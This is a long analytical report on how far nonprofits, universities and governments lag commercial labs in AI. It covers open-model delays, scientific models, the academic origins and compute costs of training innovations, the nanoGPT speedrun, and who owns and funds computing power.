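Olmo gives the most favorable result for developers outside commercial labs. According to Stanford HAI, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 released in December 2025, did about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a model with nearly 90 times as many parameters that Elon Musk's company xAI had released five months earlier. Stanford HAI's AI Index attributes the result to careful selection of training data alone, but Ai2 had also extended the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers. VentureBeat reported that the model also beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that developers often use as a test. Reinforcement learning helps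 most on problems like these, where software can check the answer, so a model that matches commercial ones on them may not match them in research or office work.

The delay is longer for Marin Snowball. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) rates it as equal in quality to GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and places it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball came out on October 29, 2026, nearly fifteen months after GPT-OSS. But GPT-OSS was not at the frontier. OpenAI compared the larger GPT-OSS model with o4-mini, from April 2025, and the smaller with o3-mini, from January 2025. Counting from those dates, the delay is 18 to 21 months.

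I would put more weight on the Snowball figure, partly because a developer has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

Snowball is also a small model, which explains part of its delay, but Olmo's delay has grown to a similar length. Olmo 3 was still Ai2's latest main generation in the list that Lin and colleagues compiled in October 2026, and the large releases in Ai2's news since August have been training software and scientific tools. If the best Olmo matches a company model from July 2025, it was 17 months behind by December 2026. About a year and a half is therefore a fair estimate of the delay in general ability, though the delay is much shorter on some mathematical tests.

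Two other models could change the estimate. One is K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion parameters and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released it on December 15, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2*. The other is Marin 535B, which has over eleven times as many active parameters as Snowball. It finished pretraining only on November 5, 2026, and testers can't fairly compare a base model with finished assistants.

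Compute explains only part of the delay. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that Marin 32B had one full-time engineer for much of its training, yet beat Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, on 24 of 42 tests of base models. Post-training seems to be harder for outsiders. Feuer writes that public reinforcement learning software is immature and that very little good training data for it is public, while some companies buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams.

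### Proteins, genomes and weather

Outsiders do much better with models that do only one kind of task. Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to rank search results by relevance. They used a handful of graphics chips and a text collection about a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's, which implies roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model was competitive with others that researchers had built on companies' open-weight models. The Waterloo team accepts that the task may be too easy to need a large model, but many scientific tasks are hard and still need far less compute than a general assistant.

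The best-known example, AlphaFold 2, came from a company, Google DeepMind. In 2020 the model won CASP, a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Apertus used.

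University groups caught up with DeepMind quickly. In mid-2021 David Baker's lab at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and about six months later MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which they reported to be similarly accurate and which companies could use freely. Both delays are about a third of the delay for general models.

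A university group was ahead in protein design, which means inventing proteins that do a particular job. Baker's laboratory turned RoseTTAFold into RFdiffusion, which generates new protein shapes, and published it in 2023. About a fifth of the designs the team tested in the laboratory attached to their targets, a far higher rate than earlier methods achieved. In 2024 Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold.

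Genomics needs more compute, and credit for its models is harder to assign. The Arc Institute, a Californian nonprofit, released Evo 2 in 2025 with several universities and Nvidia. The model learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Training its 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Marin 535B. Nvidia contributed engineers as well as computing power, so Evo 2 counts as joint work. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity, and it beat most specialised models in DeepMind's own tests. The two models do different jobs, and neither side clearly leads the field. Methods can also pass from general models to scientific ones. In *Meet Our Team* (Bushwick, 2026), Gonzalo Benegas of Open Athena says his group used many ideas from the Marin language model to build MarinDNA.

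In weather forecasting, companies developed strong AI models first, and a public body soon followed. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of the measures in its test. The Centre, which European governments fund, began regularly using its own AI model, AIFS, in February 2025. Here too, some non-commercial work depends on companies. Ai2 is developing a climate model called NeuralGCM+ with money from Google's charitable arm and technical help from Google's researchers.

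Outsiders can keep up in these fields in large part because much of the data is public. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have deposited protein structures for decades, and GraphCast learned from the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather. Universities and public agencies also employ many of the people who can tell whether a prediction makes sense. A general assistant, by contrast, has to learn thousands of unrelated tasks, and much of the best training data for them is private.

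Even "less compute" can be more than most scientists have. In *Meet our team* (Bushwick, 2026), Tim O'Donnell, who works on protein models at Open Athena, said that the computing power needed to train the models his field now uses was out of reach for all but perhaps the largest academic labs. That was one of his reasons for leaving academia for a nonprofit.

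## Where did the ideas inside leading models come from, and what did they cost to find?

Outsiders trained none of the ten largest models, but companies use methods that outsiders invented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces the methods behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the most capable open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in unusual detail. Barnett, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain these two models and three earlier ones that they grew out of.

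### Seven academic methods out of 36

Barnett labelled seven of the 36 innovations (19%) as academic and the rest as industrial. The table gives his estimates of the computing power behind each one, with hardware converted to H100-equivalents.

| Method | What it does | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization (2014) | Gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs, so that the chip can fetch data while it calculates | Negligible | Under 0.01 |
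| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| AdamW (2017) | Decides how far to adjust each weight after a batch of examples | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers that pass between layers at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with fewer trips to the chip's slower memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
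| Context parallelism (2023) | Spreads a very long text across many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
| Annealing on high-quality data (2024) | Saves the best text for the end of pretraining | 1.3 × 10²³ | Not reported |

Some of the labels are debatable. LLM.int8(), a method for doing most of a model's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, counts as industrial, but its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who worked on it with researchers from Meta and Hugging Face. Calling it academic would raise the academic share to 8 of 36 (22%). The annealing method counts as academic, but the large team behind it included people at Apple and at Toyota's research institute. If both count as joint work, the academic share is 6 of 36 (17%) without them and 8 of 36 (22%) with them. Changing one label moves the share by less than three percentage points,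 and 11 industrial methods would have to be relabeled as academic for the share to reach half.

Academics' share of the innovations has probably fallen over time. They produced 4 of the 10 that date from 2019 or earlier, but only 3 of the 26 since then. Part of this drop may be because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, as Barnett warns. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3. Without those five, academics produced 3 of the 21 later innovations (14%), still far below their earlier 40%.

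The labels also leave out people who help an idea spread. Barnett credits rotary position embedding, a way of encoding how far apart two words are, only to the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, where it originated. EleutherAI's volunteers tested it in 2021 and published an explanation and code in English, when few researchers outside China had heard of it.

### What the experiments cost

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models for ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a model to see how much it mattered. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google's researchers ran them on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all the experiments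 in about 28 hours.

Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, stops chips from storing duplicate copies of the same numbers during training. This doesn't change what the model learns, so the researchers could show that ZeRO worked without training a model to the end, but they needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of total compute.

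He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap, a limit on the computing power any one developer may use. Capping total operations at the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s.

His data support both figures. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 21 of the 36 innovations used that much or less. The hardware figure is harder to check because 13 innovations have no hardware estimate. Fourteen of the other 23 used no more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. Judging by total compute, eight H100s could have finished the work for four of the 13 within about five weeks, but would have taken more than 200 days for each of the remaining nine. Adding those four to the 14 gives 18 of 36, or half.

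The GPT-2 cap is a small budget today. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rented eight H100s for about three hours for $73, or about $3 per chip per hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that price, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $4,000.

But researchers have been using more compute every year. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, Barnett found that the total operations used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware capacity used grew by a factor of about 2.1. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments nearly doubled annually. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At Karpathy's price, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around $2 million. It is nearly as much compute as Ai2 used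 to pretrain Olmo 3 32B, its best model.

These trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, although caps at the levels he projects for 2028 might slow it.

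### What the count leaves out

The largest gap in the cost estimates is probably failed experiments, since papers mostly describe what worked. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of chips reported in 140 papers on large general-purpose models with the number each paper's author gave in a survey. In 65 cases (46%) the author had used more than the paper reported, and in 21 cases fewer. Some authors explained that they had run experiments they left out of the final version. Barnett's figures therefore underestimate what the research cost, by an unknown amount.

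He also leaves out much of the testing that comes after an idea's first paper. Some of the original papers tested a method only in small models, so a university may spend a few thousand dollars, publish a good idea, and then wait for a company to find out whether it works in large models.

These figures leave out closed models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier company's innovations may be unavailable to the rest of the industry because the data is private, the method is secret or the innovation works only with the company's own systems. Companies develop nearly all secret methods, so counting them would lower the outsiders' share. Nobody outside the companies knows how many secret innovations closed models use, but if one used 14 in addition to all 36 of Barnett's, the academic share would fall from 19% to 14%.

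An earlier study shows how much such counts depend on the rules for giving credit. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examined the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. It found 26 innovations attributed to companies that at least one of the ten models used. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. When each model's use of an innovation was counted as one adoption, Google had 55 adoptions, OpenAI 19 and Meta 13.

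Cottier and colleagues found that a few companies dominated industrial research, but their results can't show what share of ideas came from academia. They wanted to compare companies, so they excluded ideas whose authors all worked at universities, including Adam, the method that AdamW improves on. They credited Google with layer normalisation, although two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both the university and Google. RMSNorm, one of Barnett's seven academic methods, is a simplified version of layer normalisation. Cottier and colleagues describe their choices of innovations and origins as somewhat arbitrary.

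### Ideas for post-training

Barnett covered only pretraining, but developers have made many of their recent gains with methods used after pretraining. Cottier and colleagues included some of these methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came from OpenAI and DeepMind. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the second model scores highly.

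In 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to do without the second model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works on each pair of answers directly:

margin = β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

The "old" probability is the one the model gave an answer before this stage of training, and the "new" probability is the one it gives now. Training adjusts the weights to increase the margin, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.139.

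Researchers at Stanford University invented DPO and tested it on models with at most 6 billion parameters. Within about a year, Meta was using it to post-train Llama 3, a leading open-weight model whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The Stanford group also built on earlier work by others. They derived DPO from the mathematics of RLHF and tested it using models from EleutherAI and human preference data published by Anthropic.

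Credit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is more mixed. In this method, a program sets the reward, for example by checking whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. Ai2 and the University of Washington named the method in November 2024, when they published their Tülu 3 models with the data and code. But two months earlier, OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. And in 2022, researchers from Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping mainly the attempts that reached the right answer.

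Ai2 and its partners deserve credit for the name and for a recipe that anyone could follow, but not for the whole approach. Companies were already using something similar and were the first to show how much it could achieve.

### Why counting ideas equally misleads

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as SentencePiece, a convenient program for splitting text into fragments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed, using a unit called compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same quality with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10.

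Researchers started with small models and changed one part at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7x over the LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer. Combining the changes in practice gave 7.9x, because the gains overlapped.

Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain.

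The other innovation that paid off mainly at large scale was a new rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. OpenAI's researchers had recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model and text should grow equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the other innovations they included contributed a factor of 2.6:

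352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, is 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla rule for about 16%. Together, these two company innovations made up about 88% of the measured progress. They count as 2 of the 36 items on Barnett's list.

Weighting by efficiency would leave academics with at most 12%, but I think that is too low. The measure only counts savings in FLOP. FlashAttention makes training faster without changing the number of operations, so it scores nothing, even though it solved a problem that every large developer had. RMSNorm's main benefit may be more stable training, which the measure also leaves out. The transformer's score includes attention, which came from universities, and part of the Chinchilla rule's score comes from correcting another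 company's mistake.

The 88% figure is uncertain too. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to budgets many thousands of times larger. When they varied the key scaling difference by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test improvements in training data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same years. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and they cite an estimate that the move to those models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

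The transformer, the most valuable idea on the list, took far less compute to find than the Chinchilla result. Google's experiments with the transformer could run on one H100 in a little over a day, while the Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much. A university could easily have afforded the transformer experiments, but it could not have seen how valuable the idea would become, because the advantage was much smaller at the sizes it could test. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones. Researchers with little compute would probably discard those methods.

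Small developers also benefit less from such ideas once they are public. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability C is the quality of the available algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T. In the alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only those with enough compute to use them. Take a company with 1,000 units of compute and a university with 10. If A improves from 10 to 100, the company's capability rises from 10,000 to 100,000, while the university's stays at 100.

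The same paper suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because companies were rapidly increasing their compute and wanted such methods. If budgets had been steady or smaller, researchers might have looked for ideas that work well in small models. This can't be tested against the past decade, because compute grew throughout.

### What small budgets still find

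The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Keller Jordan founded in May 2024, gives unusually good evidence about cheap research. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters on eight H100s, trying to reach a fixed score at predicting unseen text as quickly as possible. Every record comes with its code, so the next contestant can build on it.

METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classified the competition's first 77 records, which were set by 36 contributors. By March 2026, these records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from ideas that originated outside the competition. Ideas taken directly from papers or existing software contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software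 library. New ideas became more common as contestants ran out of ideas that were easy to borrow, and made up a third of the records after the first 20.

The research was cheap. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work, which would cost roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. Two of the most prolific contributors said they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They mostly experimented on one H100 and rented eight only for the final tests. They spent much of their time on ideas that failed. METR also found that an original idea took about eight times as much work as a borrowed one to produce the same improvement. Its estimates of hours are rough and exclude the earlier research that contestants borrowed.

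The competition's best-known product is Muon, a method for adjusting weights that Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, developed outside the large labs. AdamW treats each weight separately, whereas Muon looks at a whole table of weights together. In an ordinary correction to such a table, a few directions of change tend to be much stronger than the rest. Muon evens them out, so the model also learns from the weaker ones. It does so by repeatedly applying a formula to the strength x of each direction:

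new x = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A weak direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. Further steps keep it between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. The formula needs only multiplication and addition, which AI chips do very quickly.

Muon made the record run 1.35 times faster. Jordan and colleagues reported that models learned over 30% more efficiently from the same text, for less than 3% extra running time. According to METR, Moonshot then used Muon for Kimi K2, and the Chinese company Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. PyTorch now offers both Jordan's version and one from Moonshot, which rescales the corrections so that developers can keep the settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

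A small group with a few chips found a method that leading companies wanted, years after the field had become expensive. Moonshot still had to do the large-scale testing. Jordan later joined OpenAI, much as Lerner and Tirole's account of careers in open source would predict.

Muon is probably an exception among the speedrun's ideas. *Measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which shares an author with the Gundlach study, went through the records and found none whose benefit clearly grew with scale. The gains were similar but slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times larger than the speedrun's. Jordan has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger sizes. Others may be useful but go unnoticed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that many recent improvements have never appeared outside the competition's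 code. A count based on published papers, like Barnett's, would miss them.

### How many chips academics have

Most academics have budgets closer to a speedrunner's than to a company's. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for days at a time. 85% of respondents had no money for cloud computing. One professor's college had only four gaming-class chips in a desktop computer. Chips have improved since then, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on this survey in November 2026.

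Published research also typically uses little hardware. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs, and that the most common type was Nvidia's A100. Four A100s have about the capacity of 1.25 H100s. Barnett had hardware figures for 23 innovations, and eight of them, including the transformer and AdamW, used no more than that.

In Hao and colleagues' sample, academics wrote 4,851 papers and companies wrote 1,425, yet academics produced only about a fifth of the innovations Barnett counted. One likely reason is that Barnett covered only pretraining, which used the most GPUs and was the subject of only 13% of the papers. Nearly half the papers were about running models after training. A similar count of innovations in post-training or in running models might well give universities a larger share.

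Much of this work needs only a modest number of chips. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, estimates that adapting or running an existing model typically takes four to eight H100s. It predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Larger shared machines exist, but the best-equipped institutions use them most. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71% of the users of national computing resources and about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

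AI agents could make chips matter more in the search for ideas. Over two weeks, the company Prime Intellect had two agents work on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimiser, starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents beat the human record of 2,990 training steps with 2,930. Their roughly 10,000 runs took 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost over $40,000 even at H100 prices. The agents relied heavily on ideas from human contestants, and they made no progress when the company required them to find new ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later experiment with 18 models, in which the best model, working without internet access, closed 82% of the gap to a newer human record, again by combining methods similar to known ones.

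METR ran agents on the main speedrun, and chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of computing time, so better software could reduce the chip costs. But the human contestants needed only a few thousand dollars' worth of chips because they came up with the ideas and chose which experiments to run themselves. A research group that uses agents for this work can buy more of it, and companies can buy far more than universities.

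## Can nonprofits, universities and governments afford a frontier model?

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as Apertus 1.5, and finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies have published no compute figures for their leading 2026 models, but outside analysts roughly estimate that the largest used around 10²⁷ FLOP.

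### What a frontier model costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip per hour

Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 350 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed. Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the total would be $520 million to $1 billion. The actual cost could be higher because reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time than pretraining does.

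A company that owns its chips pays less for a training run, since each run uses up only part of the chips' working life. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to track costs on this basis and finds that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. GPT-4's chips and energy cost about $40 million, so the record is now about $400 million in 2023 dollars. The record has doubled every year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured in 2024.

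Staff are also a major expense. In the same 2024 study, Epoch AI found that they accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, compared with 47–67% for hardware and only 2–6% for energy.

The final run is also a small part of the computing bill. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 10% of it went into the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs were also a minority of spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, making up 23% of the $141 million MiniMax spent over a year and 12% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. At these ratios, a research programme with a $500 million final run would spend $2 billion to $5 billion on computing in total.

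A developer that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

The leading companies now spend far more than this, although much of the money pays for running models for customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Companies can raise such sums because investors expect a return. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it depends on donors and grants.

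### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Google owned about a quarter of that capacity and Chinese customers just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

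Governments and universities once owned most of the computing power in large GPU clusters. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had both public and private owners. Epoch AI found that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. If both rates continued for another year, the public share would have been about 11% in 2026.

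Even 15% is probably too high an estimate of the public share. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and it covers government machines much better than company machines because governments announce theirs. If the dataset included every public machine, the true public share in 2025 would have been 1.5% to 3%.

The gap between the largest public and private machines has also widened. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the most powerful known public machine for AI in May 2025, with less than a quarter of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. Epoch AI expected a newer xAI site, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 25 times El Capitan's computing power.

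### The Allen Institute for AI

Ai2 is a good test of what a nonprofit can afford, since it had a rich founder, a skilled team and support from both government and industry. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set it up in Seattle in 2014. It released its first Olmo model in early 2024 and its largest, Olmo 3 32B, in November 2025. By early 2026 it had about 200 staff, and people had downloaded its models and other releases more than 33 million times.

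In August 2025 Ai2 announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for science. This is a very large grant by academic standards, but it also supports four universities and pays for new hardware. Even if Ai2 spent all $152 million renting chips at $3 an hour each, it would get about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of what xAI used for Grok 4.

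On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money. He added that Ai2 would continue with Olmo and had full funding for its 2026 programmes.

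Later that month, Farhadi joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's image and video models; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer. Hajishirzi was also a lead researcher on the $152 million project.

Ai2's main funder was changing its approach to funding at the same time. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, had been giving the institute a general annual budget. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was moving to grants for specific proposals and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building general models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its broader strategy. The fund's caution is understandable, because its whole endowment would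 have covered about four weeks of Anthropic's computing bill at the late-2026 rate.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Olmo, left Ai2 later in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, on his site Interconnects, he says the models were influential but "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of the same size. He had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July 2025, but it came out in November, and he never got another big post-training project started after that. He thinks fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been and are falling further behind.

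Yet Lambert doesn't think Ai2 failed. He values its models as research infrastructure, because students elsewhere can use the published data and code to ask questions Ai2 has no time for. Olmicro, a set of five base models that Ai2 released in November 2026, fits that role. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and are meant for studying how models learn on modest hardware.

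Ai2 lost several of its leading model builders to a company within weeks, while all its programmes for the year still had funding. Money alone may not explain the departures, since Farhadi and Hilf had discussed the change for six months and researchers move jobs for many reasons. To keep such people, a nonprofit would have to offer them far more computing power, and its donors would have to increase their support every year.

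### What governments have built

Governments have larger budgets than foundations, and some have already paid for large models. The table compares three of these models with the largest company training run known when each was released. The estimates use the same formula as those for Olmo and Apertus 1.5.

| Model | Public support | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest known company run at the time |
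|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (July 2022) | French public supercomputer | 384 Nvidia A100s | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B (September 2023) | Abu Dhabi government institute | Up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | Swiss public supercomputer | 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |

BLOOM used about 15% as much compute as the largest company training run at the time, Falcon about 18% and Apertus just over 1%. Apertus used the most compute of the three, but company runs had grown much faster.

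BLOOM was cheap to train, using computing time worth about €3 million that French research agencies gave the project. It was the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 but came two years later. Falcon 180B came closer to the frontier, and its training run was among the ten largest then known by compute. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, rented chips from Amazon to train it rather than wait to build its own machine. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller.

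Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, which would cost $18 million at $3 per chip-hour. Switzerland's federal universities and research institutes have also promised the wider programme behind it CHF 20 million through 2028. These are large sums for academic research, but they would not pay for a tenth of Grok 4's final run.

The largest current European project is OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions with a budget of €37.4 million. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that it has received more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. If every chip matched an H100, that would give about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as Apertus 1.5 used. However, some of the machines use older chips, and the project will train more than one model. Tan and colleagues add that European countries had earlier split their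 limited computing time among models for French, Swedish, Finnish, Italian and other languages, so no single project had enough for a frontier model.

Other European programmes mainly provide equipment. The European Union's 19 "AI factories" give researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers, along with training and advice. The EU also plans "AI gigafactories", run by partnerships of governments and companies. When first announced in February 2025, the plan offered €20 billion of investment for sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A site of that size could train a frontier model, but the programme is meant to supply computing power to many customers, and someone else would have to assemble the team and pay for the model.

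The United States has also concentrated on access. In January 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time, data and software. The NSF began a pilot a year later that relied partly on donations, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. The pilot divided its resources among hundreds of projects. This suits universities, where most research needs only a few chips, but it leaves no project with enough computing to train a frontier model.

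The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more ambitious. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and use it to train scientific models and build AI agents. The department announced more than $320 million for the work in December 2025. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the government is using the commercial labs as suppliers for this project rather than trying to replace them.

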